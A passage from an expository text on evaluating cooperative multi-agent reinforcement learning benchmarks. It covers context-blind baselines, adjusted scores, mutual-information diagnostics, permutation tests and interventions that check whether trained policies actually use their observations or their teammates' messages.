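Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the observations contribute to a trained team's estimates of its future return (Q-values). For three trained QMIX teams per map, they blanked out all features of the game state and the observations, then trained a new network to predict the original Q-values from what remained, which was little more than the timestep. They trained the network on 8,192 episodes and tested it on another 4,096. The table gives its root-mean-square error as a percentage of the average Q-value.

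| Map | Error with all features hidden | Error with nothing hidden | Open-loop play |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5m_vs_6m` | 21% | 14% | Failed |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 12% | 5.2% | Failed |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 8.7% | 4.1% | Failed |
| `corridor` | 7.8% | 3.7% | Failed |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | 7.2% | 1.8% | Did well with QMIX |
| `8m_vs_9m` | 6.1% | 3.6% | Won often |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 5.1% | 3.6% | Won often |

The results of open-loop play suggest caution about Ellis and colleagues' conclusion that the observations add little. They emphasise that the error was below 10% on all but two maps, but no open-loop policy succeeded on `corridor`, where the error was only 7.8%. A network can predict a team's prospects fairly well from the time elapsed and still fail to identify the best action, because that choice may depend on small differences between Q-values.

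The errors rank the maps sensibly, with the four failures at the top. But the last failure and the first success are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so no obvious threshold separates maps that need context from those that don't. The regression is therefore a useful supplement to open-loop training but not a replacement for it.

### Redesigning the task

When a context-blind policy scores too well, a benchmark's designers can change the task. Ellis and colleagues did this in SMACv2, which draws each team's units at random from three types at the start of each battle and varies their starting positions. In some battles the two armies start as mirror images on opposite sides, and in others the enemies surround the agents' team. Agents therefore do not know in advance which unit they will control or where it will start. SMACv2 also gives each type of unit its true sight range and, with a small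 minimum, its true attack range, where the original used the same ranges for all.

In repeated tests on SMACv2, an open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where MAPPO and QMIX with full observations won often. Hiding all features raised the error in Q-value predictions by at least 12 percentage points on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most about 7 on the original SMAC maps.

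Sticky actions, the earlier remedy for single-agent Atari games, add randomness at every step of the episode. At each step, the game has a fixed chance, usually 25%, of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. If a memorised sequence has 50 actions and no two neighbouring actions are the same, the chance that the game carries it out exactly is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million.

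Random starts and sticky actions test different abilities. Random starts require an agent to cope with many situations, but it may not have to keep watching. If a battle unfolds predictably once it begins, the agent could in principle look at the starting positions and then play a memorised sequence that suits them. Sticky actions disrupt the agent's plan throughout the episode, so it has to keep correcting it, but every episode can still begin in the same way. Testing both abilities requires both kinds of randomness.

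Beating the open-loop baseline on SMACv2 shows that some context matters, but not how much of it the agents use. Tessera and colleagues examined how much they use in a later audit of similar maps.

### Training blind agents

A blind agent uses the same network and learning algorithm as the agents in the benchmark, but its observations are blank. If it has memory, its output can still vary because its internal state changes from step to step. It can therefore track time and learn a schedule without receiving the timestep.

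Blind training is useful when there are too many constant actions to test each one. In MaBrax, a set of simulated robot tasks, several agents each control part of one robot's body and try to move it forward. Each agent normally observes the angles and speeds of its own joints and those of its neighbours. With ten settings for each of eight joints, a robot would have 100 million constant actions.

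Tessera and colleagues trained agents on MaBrax with no observations, not even the timestep. They report that these blind agents still earned "non-trivial returns" on a range of robot configurations. They consider this a stronger version of the problem in SMAC, where the open-loop agents observed the timestep.

The severity of the problem depends on how much better agents do when they can see their context. Walking tasks often give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and a policy may collect much of it without moving forward. A return well above zero could therefore be an easy minimum that every policy reaches, or most of the return available.

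Blind training can also underestimate the score that context-blind policies can reach. In the Prediction Game, if all four agents always choose action 1 and always predict action 1, every prediction is correct and the team earns the maximum. The value of context in that game is therefore zero. The best sighted team still outscored the best blind team by 0.74, a difference that reflects how well each team learned. Checking the constant policies first would have revealed this without any training.

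### Adjusting returns for the baseline

Once the evaluator has a baseline, a simple formula shows how much of the available improvement an algorithm achieves:

adjusted score = (*R* − *B*) / (*R*best − *B*)

Here *R* is the algorithm's return, *B* is the context-blind baseline and *R*best is the best known return on the task. The adjusted score is 0 for an algorithm that matches the baseline and 1 for one that matches the best known return. In the earlier game where one context occurs 90% of the time, a constant pair earns 0.90 and the optimum is 1. A trained pair that earns 0.95 has a return only 0.05 higher than the constant pair's, but its adjusted score is 0.5. In Trade Comm the baseline is so low that the adjustment hardly changes the scores.

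The adjusted score stays the same if the designers add a fixed bonus to every return, whereas the percentage gap in Coopetition-Gym shrinks even though the agents behave as before.

Adjusted scores can be negative. In the earlier ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with its three kinds of partner equally common, always defecting averages 24.7, and no fixed schedule does better. The best policy that responds to its partner's moves averages 29.7. It defects twice, which is enough to identify the partner. It then keeps defecting against the two constant partners, but cooperates with tit for tat until the last round, when it defects again. A policy of playing tit for tat averages 23.0, so its adjusted score is (23.0 − 24.7) / (29.7 − 24.7), or about −0.3.

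The formula is unusable when the denominator is zero, as in the lamp game, and unreliable when it is small compared with the uncertainty in the returns. Suppose *R* and *B* each have a standard error of 0.01. The adjusted score then has a standard error of about 0.14 if the denominator is 0.10, but about 0.7 if it is 0.02, which makes most comparisons meaningless. As a rule of thumb, the denominator should be at least ten times the standard error of the difference between *R* and *B*. Uncertainty in the denominator adds further error, especially if *R*best is the luckiest of many runs.

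The collective-action games in Coopetition-Gym fail this test. The best known return exceeds the return of the best constant action by only about 12,000, while the two published figures for the average reference return differ by about 35,000. MASAC, which earns 95% of what the best constant action earns, would get an adjusted score of −5.5, and MAPPO would get −97. Scores like these from a few tasks would dominate any average over a benchmark. For such tasks, the evaluator should report the raw returns next to the baseline and omit the adjusted score.

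## Measuring whether a policy's output depends on its context

An evaluator can find out how much of its context an agent uses from ordinary test episodes alone, by recording each action with the context in which the agent took it and measuring how far the two vary together. Comparing returns with the context-blind baseline does not provide this information.

### Splitting the output variance

The simplest measure is output variance, the average squared distance of the actions from their mean. If it is zero across all steps and episodes, the policy gave the same output in every context that came up. A positive variance does not show that the output depends on context, because actions can vary for other reasons.

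The law of total variance separates these sources of variation:

total variance = variance within contexts + variance between context means

Variance within contexts is how much the actions vary when the context is fixed, averaged over contexts. Variance between context means is how much the average action differs across contexts. The table splits the variance this way for an agent that contributes a share of its endowment, from 0 to 1, in a game with two equally likely contexts.

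| Policy | Mean | Total variance | Within contexts | Between context means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random: anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Alternating: 0.6, then 1.0, whatever the context | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Responsive: 0.6 in context 1, 1.0 in context 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Every output of the alternating policy is 0.2 from the mean, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The policy alternates in both contexts, so its mean is 0.8 in each. The responsive policy uses the same two outputs equally often, so it has the same overall mean and variance. But its output never varies within a context, so all of its variance comes from the difference between the context means. Ranking by total variance would put the random policy above the responsive one.

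The variance between context means is therefore a limited measure of context dependence. It requires numerical actions, which rules out choices such as attack, retreat and heal. It also misses any response to context that leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose an agent always contributes 0.8 in context 1, and contributes either 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability in context 2. Its behaviour depends on the context, but both means are 0.8, so the variance between them is zero.

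### Action entropy

Entropy measures variation without treating actions as numbers. If the agent takes action *a* with overall frequency *p(a)*, the entropy in bits is

*H(A)* = −Σ *p(a)* log₂ *p(a)*

The entropy of a policy's actions is 0 bits for a constant action, 1 bit for two equally frequent actions and about 3.3 bits for ten. It does not separate the alternating and responsive policies either, because both have 1 bit.

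Computing the entropy within each context and taking the average doesn't help either. This average, the conditional entropy *H(A | C)*, is zero both for a constant policy and for a policy that picks a different fixed action in every context.

Researchers who train language-model agents often monitor entropy to check that the model's reasoning stays healthy. Wang and colleagues found that entropy can stay high even when the reasoning stops depending on the prompt. The text varies between attempts, but in the same way for every task. They call this template collapse, and classify reasoning by whether it varies between attempts at the same input and whether it depends on the input.

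| | Depends on the input | Ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| Varies for the same input | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Hardly varies for the same input | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

In these terms, an agent that always presses left shows low-entropy collapse. An agent that presses left 70% of the time in every context shows template collapse, which a check on entropy alone would miss. Wang and colleagues also found that their entropy measures had a slightly negative rank correlation with their models' final performance, between −0.11 and −0.14, while a measure of dependence on the input reached +0.39. The latter correlation is moderate and comes from language-model agents, so it may not carry over to other kinds of agent.

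### Mutual information

The standard measure of dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the action:

*I(C; A)* = *H(A)* − *H(A | C)* = Σ *p(c, a)* log₂ [*p(c, a)* / (*p(c)* *p(a)*)]

The sum runs over all pairs of context and action, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Rearranging the formula shows that the total entropy of actions equals the mutual information plus the average entropy within contexts. The law of total variance splits variance in a similar way.

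In the table of contribution policies, the responsive policy has a mutual information of 1 bit and the other three have zero. Mutual information also detects context dependence in the agent whose mean action was 0.8 in both contexts. Its actions have an entropy of 1.5 bits overall and an average of 0.5 bits within contexts, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

Psychologists use the same quantity to study human decisions. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021) calls the mutual information between states and actions "policy complexity" and treats it as the memory needed to store the policy. Policy complexity is lowest when the distribution of actions is the same in every state and highest when each state has its own action (Lai and Gershman, 2024, *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*). The 2024 paper measures the randomness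 of choices separately, by the conditional entropy.

Gershman and Lai also plot the highest average reward that a policy can earn at each level of complexity. For a benchmark task, the curve's height at zero complexity is the return of the best constant policy, and its total rise is how much more a policy can earn by using context. In a single-agent version of the earlier game with a 90/10 split, the curve starts at 0.90 and reaches 1 at 0.47 bits, which is all the information in the context. This amount is small because the context is nearly always the same.

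Mutual information does not measure whether the response is good. An agent that takes the wrong action in both contexts of the 90/10 game also has a mutual information of 0.47 bits, but it earns nothing. The evaluator should therefore consider mutual information together with the return.

### Computing it from the policy itself

Many evaluators estimate mutual information from counts of the agent's actions. If they can query the policy for its action probabilities, they can do better with a method Wang and colleagues use for language models. Wang and colleagues sample several pieces of reasoning for each prompt in a batch, then compute the probability the model assigns to each sample under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, a sample is usually most probable under the prompt that produced it. Otherwise, the correct prompt ranks first only by chance, or 1.56%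 of the time with 64 prompts.

The same method works for an agent with a list of possible actions. The evaluator divides the probability of each action given the agent's actual observation by its average probability over a batch of other observations. The average logarithm of this ratio estimates the mutual information. For a constant policy, every ratio is 1, so the estimate is exactly zero, even if the policy is random and the sample is small. An estimate from counts may not be zero in that case.

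### The diagnostics in the 2026 audit

Tessera and colleagues audited cooperative benchmarks with six diagnostics. One compares returns, and the other five use mutual information estimated from the behaviour of trained agents.

- The **memory–reactive gap** is the return of agents with a recurrent network minus that of agents without memory, for runs with the same algorithm and random seed.
- **Observation–action relevance** (OAR) measures how well the current observation predicts the agent's action.
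- **History–action relevance** (HAR) measures how much the agent's history adds to that prediction.
- **Private information flow** measures how much one agent's history and observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond the teammate's own history and observation.
- **Action–action coupling** measures how far two agents' simultaneous actions go together beyond what their current observations explain.
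- **Directed action information** measures how much one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, beyond the teammate's own past, averaged over the episode.

With *O* for the current observation, *A* for the action and *H* for the history, the formulas for the two kinds of relevance are

OAR = *I(O; A)*, normalised as *I(O; A)* / *H(A)*

HAR = *I(H; A | O)*, normalised as *I(H; A | O)* / *H(A | O)*

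The conditional mutual information *I(H; A | O)* is the information that the history adds about the action once the observation is known. *H* is the hidden state of a recurrent network (the numbers it carries from step to step) or, for a network without memory, a window of recent observations. Normalising each measure gives the share of the uncertainty about the action that it explains, from 0 to 1.

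The four teams in the lamp game show why the audit needs both measures. The values below assume recurrent networks, a lamp that turns red or green at random, and enough data for exact results.

| Team | OAR | HAR |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: always left | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop: left on odd steps, right on even steps | 0 | 1 bit |
| Reactive: left on red, right on green | 1 bit | 0 |
| Memory-based: right if the lamp has just changed colour | 0 | 1 bit |

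The memory-based team has an OAR of zero even though its actions depend on the lamp, because the current colour alone doesn't show whether the lamp has just changed. An evaluator who used only OAR would class this team with the constant one. The open-loop team has the same profile as the memory-based team, because its hidden state must track odd and even steps to play the schedule. A high HAR can therefore come from counting steps without using the lamp.

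### The permutation null and the decision rules

Mutual information estimated from finite data is rarely exactly zero, even when the true value is zero. Tessera and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with a permutation null. They shuffle the order of each agent's actions within each episode, which preserves how often the agent takes each action but breaks the link between its actions and everything else, and then recompute the measure. They count the original estimate as meaningful only if it exceeds the average of the shuffled estimates.

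The audit concludes that agents benefit from memory if the memory–reactive gap is significantly above zero (*p* < 0.05, one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test) and the HAR of the recurrent agents exceeds its null. It concludes that teammate information helps to predict actions if private information flow exceeds its null. It classifies coordination as synchronous if action–action coupling exceeds its null, and as temporal if directed action information exceeds its null.

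For the information measures, Tessera and colleagues take the highest value across agents and then across the four combinations of algorithm and network, so a property counts as absent only if no agent displayed it under any combination. They call this conservative, which is true for concluding that a property is absent, but it also makes it easy to conclude that one is present. When there is no real dependence, an estimate will exceed the average of its null distribution about half the time, and the highest of four independent estimates will do so about 94% of the time. A stricter rule would require the original value to exceed 95% of the shuffled values and would adjust for the number of agents and algorithms tried.

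### What the audit found

The audit covers 37 scenarios. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO on them, each with and without memory, except that they left MAPPO out of the first version of Overcooked. The scenarios come from these suites:

- MPE, in which simple particles move around a plane
- SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft challenge SMAC, with maps in the style of both SMAC and SMACv2
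- MaBrax, the robot-control tasks
- Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own
- Overcooked, a simulated kitchen, whose second version hides some information from each cook

The table gives the number of scenarios that met each decision rule.

| Suite | Benefit from memory | Teammate information helps | Synchronous coordination | Temporal coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
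| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, version 2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

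HAR exceeded its null in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that gives them no advantage over using the current observation alone. The finding about returns is better supported than the one about HAR because it relies on a significance test rather than estimates of information.

Even so, the 21 scenarios without a gain are a mixed group. In the five from the first version of Overcooked, each agent sees the whole state, so there is no reason to expect memory to help. The median difference was negative in 14 of the 21, with recurrent agents falling short by more than 1,000 points on one MaBrax task with a four-legged robot. Since a policy can always ignore its memory, these deficits reflect difficulty in training. An algorithm that could learn to use memory might still benefit from it on some of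 these tasks. On Hanabi, for example, Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to the failure of IPPO and MAPPO to exploit recurrent networks.

With the same algorithm, the measures varied with the design of the three MPE tasks. In one, a speaker who cannot move sees the goal and must guide a listener using a narrow message channel. This task had the highest directed action information, above 0.15 on the normalised scale, and the largest gain from memory. In another, agents must spread out over several landmarks without communicating. This task had the highest HAR and private information flow. In the third, agents can exchange goal information over a wide channel at every step. This task had the lowest HAR, about 0.06.

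Private information flow appeared in 67% of the maps in both generations of StarCraft-style benchmarks. SMACv2's designers wanted agents to need information that only a teammate holds. Tessera and colleagues suggest that several original maps already had this property and that the redesign may not have increased it as intended. However, the newer group contains only three maps, so a different result on one map would have changed its rate to 33% or 100%.

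The measure itself is also flawed, because the true value of private information flow is zero for every team. Each agent in these benchmarks chooses its action from its own history and observation, so once both are known, nothing a teammate knows can improve the prediction of that action. The estimate can still be positive if the estimator misses relevant information in the agent's own record and the teammate's record supplies an easier clue. The measure may then track something about the design, as the jump from 20% to 82% between the versions of Overcooked suggests, but it does not show that private information passed from one agent to another.

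### Policies that hardly vary

The normalised measures fail for constant policies, the ones an evaluator most wants to catch. A constant policy has zero action entropy and zero mutual information, so its normalised OAR is zero divided by zero. Software may report this as a missing value, and an average over agents may then silently leave out the constant ones. In the audit, at least one measure is undefined for this reason on four of the five MaBrax tasks.

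However, an undefined value does not prove that a policy is constant. MaBrax actions are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity can be zero or negative even if the quantity varies. For example, the random policy in the earlier table draws its contribution uniformly between 0 and 1, which has zero entropy under this definition. The evaluator can settle such cases by checking the output variance first. If the variance is zero, context dependence is also zero, and the ratio is unnecessary.

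Policies that almost never vary cause the opposite error. Suppose an agent takes action 1 in 99.9% of steps and switches to action 2 only in one rare context. The context fully determines the action, so the normalised OAR is 1, its maximum, but the unnormalised value is only about 0.011 bits. Reporting both figures prevents either from misleading the reader.

### Actions and observations that share a clock

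An open-loop policy can also appear to depend on its observations, because in most games both its actions and its observations change over time. In a battle, units lose health and the armies draw closer, so an agent that plays back a fixed schedule tends to take its late actions when it sees late-game observations.

Suppose the lamp game is modified so that the lamp is red 90% of the time in the first three steps and green 90% of the time in the last three. A team presses left for three steps and then right for three, without looking at the lamp. Left coincides with red, or right with green, in 90% of steps, so the OAR is 0.53 bits. Shuffling the actions within episodes breaks this pattern, so the null is close to zero. The audit's rule would therefore wrongly class the team as responding to the lamp.

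The results on StarCraft maps fit this concern. On `3s5z`, where an open-loop policy did as well as one with full observations in the original SMAC, IPPO without memory had a normalised OAR of 0.64 in the audit. On `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, where every open-loop policy failed, it was 0.62. On the SMACv2-style map with five units per team it was 0.29, although open-loop policies do badly on such maps. OAR describes how the trained agents behave but is a poor guide to whether an open-loop policy would have done as well.

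The solution is to compare episodes at the same timestep. For a discrete confounder, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general rule of grouping the data by the confounder's value and shuffling only within groups. Here the confounder is the timestep. In the modified lamp game, every episode has the same action at step two, so shuffling actions between episodes at that step changes nothing. The null therefore equals the original estimate, and the apparent dependence disappears.

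*Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains* describes a similar method used in neuroscience, "trial shuffling", which moves a neuron's whole recording to another trial with the same starting point. The method can overlook real coordination between neurons if their responses are precisely timed, because shuffling preserves that timing. This is an advantage for detecting open-loop policies, since behaviour that depends only on time should not count as dependence on context.

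Shuffling whole episodes is also safer than shuffling single steps, because neighbouring steps resemble each other. According to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, slow drifts can make unrelated signals look significantly correlated. If an agent's position and actions both change slowly, shuffling single steps treats a few independent stretches of play as hundreds of independent samples, and the null distribution is too narrow.

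*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends re-pairing whole trials too, but notes that ten trials allow at most 100 pairings. It suggests shifting one recording in time when there are too few trials. Shifting is unsuitable here because it moves the actions away from their timesteps, which brings back the original error. An evaluator who can run more episodes should do that instead. When episodes differ in length, only those still running at a given step can supply a comparison for that step.

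### Small samples and conditional measures

Information estimates computed from counts tend to be too high. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two simulated neurons that respond at random, regardless of the stimulus. Chance patterns in the data make the responses look informative, more so with 100 samples than with 1,000. The bias shrinks with more samples and grows with more categories.

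A standard approximation for the bias, in bits, is (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2) for *m* actions, *n* contexts and *N* independent samples. An agent that picks at random among ten actions, in a game whose observations fall into 50 groups, would appear to have about 0.32 bits of mutual information after 1,000 steps, nearly 10% of its action entropy. After 100,000 steps the bias would be about 0.003 bits. The problem is much worse when the contexts are histories, because five such observations in a row have more than 300 million possible values.

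Estimates from shuffled data have a similar bias, so a common correction is to subtract their average from the original estimate. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009) include this option in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, and warn that the bias of an uncorrected estimate can be as large as the information itself. But Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias is smaller when the true information is high. Shuffled data contain no true information, so the subtraction may remove too much from the estimate for an agent that responds to its context.

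More sophisticated estimators do not remove the difficulty. The audit uses nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate probabilities from the distances between data points. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) states that no estimator is accurate in all cases, and that common ones fail when there are about as many samples as dimensions, or fewer. It reports reliable estimates from neural networks with as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, but only if a few underlying factors account for the dependence.

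Conditional measures such as HAR test whether history matters beyond the current observation, so the shuffled data should keep the link between observation and action and break only the link with history. The audit's shuffle breaks both links. *Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022), a study of drivers, concludes that a complete shuffle like this one does not test conditional independence accurately.

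Normalisation adds to the distortion. In Overcooked, the observation typically explains about three quarters of the action entropy, so HAR is divided by the remaining quarter. After the shuffle, the observation explains almost nothing, so the divisor is about four times as large, which lowers the null. An estimate that consisted entirely of bias could therefore far exceed its null.

A better null exchanges actions only between steps with similar observations. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) does this by drawing each replacement from a data point's nearest neighbours. This restriction makes the test less sensitive. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that no valid test can detect much if samples rarely share similar values of the conditioning variable,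 as is likely when an observation consists of dozens of numbers. *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* (2026) proves that a complete shuffle gives the correct error rate in large samples for two particular test statistics, neither of which the audit uses.

Agents without memory provide a direct check on the estimator. Given the current observation, such an agent's history cannot affect its action, so its true HAR is zero. Yet the audit reports normalised values of 0.10 to 0.17 for these agents in the first version of Overcooked, and in four of its five kitchens these values are higher than those for recurrent agents. On the four-legged robot task, IPPO has a value of 0.46 without memory and 0.02 with it. Errors this large could account for many of the positive HAR values, so the finding of history dependence in all 37 scenarios is only weakly supported.

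Estimates also differ between studies. Tessera and colleagues (2025) found that the mutual information between observations and actions was 69% of its maximum in Hanabi and 22% on a SMACv2-style map with five units. In the audit, IPPO's values are 10% to 11% in Hanabi and 29% to 33% on that map, which reverses the order. The audit divides by the entropy of the agents' actual actions instead of the highest possible entropy, but that change can only raise a percentage, so it can't explain the lower values in Hanabi. Comparisons within one study are safer. In the Prediction Game, for example, Tessera and colleagues found low mutual information when all four agents learned together, and much higher values when two of them followed preset cycles that the others had to work out.

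Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased in small samples, especially with long histories or many actions, and advise caution with borderline cases. They also stress that the diagnostics describe agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO, so a stronger or weaker algorithm could produce a different profile on the same task. The measures capture statistical dependence, not causation. An action and an observation can vary together because both reflect something else, so testing whether the observation affects the action requires changing the observation.

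## Changing the observations or the partner to see whether behaviour changes

An evaluator can test whether observations affect a policy's actions by changing only the observations and checking whether the actions change. Recorded data cannot settle this. In the modified lamp game, a team that followed a schedule without looking at the lamp still appeared to depend on it, because the lamp and the team's actions both changed over time. If the evaluator switches the lamp from red to green at step two, the team presses the same buttons as before, so the lamp has no effect on it.

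Correlations can also miss a real effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two players whose payoffs change at random every round. Player 1 truthfully announces its next action, and player 2 picks the best reply. The best reply to the same announcement differs from round to round, so over many rounds the announcements and replies look unrelated. Changing the announcement within one round, with the payoffs fixed, shows that player 2 responds to it.

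### Whether the task needs context and whether the policy uses it

These two questions require different experiments. To find out whether a task needs context, the evaluator trains new agents without it and compares the returns. To find out whether a particular policy uses context, the evaluator keeps the policy fixed and alters its input during test episodes. The lamp game and the earlier game with a 90/10 split show that all four combinations of answers are possible.

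| | The policy uses context | The policy ignores context |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs context | 90/10 game: both agents always play the action that fits | 90/10 game: both agents always play action 1 |
| The task does not need context | Lamp game: left on red, right on green | Lamp game: always left |

Confusing the two experiments leads to wrong conclusions. If the evaluator shows one member of the reactive lamp team the wrong colours, the team's score falls, even though a team that has never seen the lamp can get full marks. The drop shows that this team relies on the lamp, but not that the game requires it.

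Lowe and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in research on agents that learn to communicate. To compare how much different algorithms gain from communication, they recommend training each one from scratch with and without a message channel, rather than removing the channel at test time. They add that agents trained without a channel may earn just as much by settling on a convention. Equal returns are therefore not evidence that the agents with a channel ignored their messages.

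### Zeroing, noise and substitution

The next table shows how four lamp-game teams respond to two changes. In the first, players see the lamp colours from another episode instead of the real ones. In the second, a player who always presses left replaces one member of the team. Scores are averages out of six.

| Team | Actions that change with the substitute lamp | Score if one player sees the substitute | Score if both see the same substitute | Score with the new partner |
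|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always left | 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Open-loop: left on odd steps, right on even steps | 0% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Reactive: left on red, right on green | 50% | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Memory-based: right if the lamp has just changed colour | 42% | 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

When both players see the same substitute lamp, no team loses a point, although the reactive team changes half its actions. The evaluator should therefore record actions as well as returns, and alter one agent's observations at a time. A stochastic policy's actions vary even when nothing has changed, so the evaluator should compare action probabilities instead of single actions.

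To isolate the effect of a changed observation, the evaluator can take a recorded history, change one observation and compute the policy's action probabilities at that point without continuing the game. If the game continues and the policy acts differently, later observations will change too, which makes the first effect hard to separate from its consequences. Continuing the game is still useful for measuring how much the change lowers the policy's payoff.

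Setting observations to zero is the simplest alteration, but its results are hard to interpret. As Lowe and colleagues point out, neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so zeroed messages can make an agent fail even if the messages contained no useful information. A feature that equals 1 throughout training carries no information, but the network may use it as a fixed term, so setting it to zero changes the output. Teams that rely on a convention produce such features, because each agent sees its partners do the same thing every time. Zeroing can therefore make a constant policy look responsive. Zero may also be a meaningful value. If the game codes red as 0 and green as 1, an agent whose lamp input is set to zero sees a red lamp.

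Adding noise keeps the observations closer to familiar values, and the evaluator can increase it gradually. In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues added noise in two of the particle tasks, Simple Spread (covering landmarks without communicating) and Simple Reference (sharing goals over a channel), using memoryless agents trained with IPPO. The noise on each feature had a standard deviation of up to half the feature's own. Returns fell more in Simple Spread, where the agents' actions also had higher mutual information with their observations.

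This result fits the view that mutual information indicates reliance on observations, but it is weak evidence because it compares only two tasks, which differ in many other ways. For example, covering a landmark requires accurate positions, which noise blurs directly, while an agent can still identify a goal from a short list despite a good deal of noise.

Resistance to noise does not show that a policy ignores its observations. In the lamp game, with red coded as 0 and green as 1, the lamp's standard deviation is 0.5, so the strongest noise in the test would have a standard deviation of 0.25. A player who treats any value above 0.5 as green would misread the lamp only 2.3% of the time. If each player's noise is independent, the reactive team would still match buttons in about 96% of steps, although its actions depend entirely on the lamp. Tessera and colleagues also caution that high mutual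 information does not guarantee sensitivity to noise.

Replacing the agent's observation with one from another episode avoids unfamiliar values, because the substitute comes from actual play. Taking it from the same timestep also preserves any information about time, so a policy that uses its observations only as a clock will keep to its schedule. The evaluator should replace the whole observation, because mixing features from two episodes can produce impossible situations, such as a dead unit that is still firing.

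Substitution has two weaknesses. The new observation may contradict what an agent with memory has already seen, and the agent may react to the contradiction. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the whole history up to that step, as the lamp table assumes for the memory-based team. The substitute may also be too similar to the original. In the modified lamp game, where the lamp shows its usual colour 90% of the time, the colours in two episodes differ at a given step only 18% of the time. Even a policy that always follows the lamp would change only 18% of its actions, so the evaluator should count changes only at steps where the two observations differ.

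### Sending informative messages and acting on them

Messages from a teammate are a form of context, and research on emergent communication, in which agents invent their own signals during training, shows that correlations can mislead. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. Most of the measures they reviewed detect only positive signalling.

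In one set of experiments, two agents exchanged messages before choosing actions in a game with a payoff table that both could see. When the payoffs were the same every round and the agents' interests partly agreed, the agents did not learn to communicate, and each settled on a single action. When the payoffs changed at random every round, the agents' messages began to predict their own next actions, which counts as emergent communication by the usual measures.

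Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The original messages could no longer be useful, yet they predicted the sender's actions just as well. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action for three sizes of payoff table.

| Training | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
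| Receiver sees a random message instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output not trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows explain the result. Each agent normally used one network for both messages and actions. That network learned to distinguish situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message output tended to differ between those situations. With separate networks, the relationship between messages and actions almost disappeared.

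Lowe and colleagues tested directly for listening by holding the payoffs fixed, trying every possible message and measuring the effect on the receiver's action probabilities. They call this measure the causal influence of communication. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The messages were also largely redundant, because a separate network could predict the opponent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

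Inspecting the receiver's network can rule out listening but cannot confirm it. If every weight on the message inputs is zero, the message cannot affect the agent. But in these experiments, the weights on messages were about as large as those on payoffs, even though the messages had little effect.

Later papers disagree about how strictly to define listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and proposes a stricter version that also requires sensitivity. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening even if it disregards a message after processing it. To detect constant policies, an evaluator needs a definition based on behaviour, because a policy can process its input and still always give the same output.

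Under the original definition, an agent could also count as listening merely because it reacts to an unfamiliar input, since the definition compares its behaviour after a real message with its behaviour after an all-zero message. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied pairs of language-model agents in which one passes its internal numerical state, instead of text, to another that answers a question. To separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of its presence, they compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the real message, and with a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different question.

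The table shows the effects in percentage points for two sizes of the model Qwen3 on two sets of math problems. The first column of figures is roughly the sum of the other two.

| Problems and model | Effect of adding the real message | Effect of adding a message about another question | Extra effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
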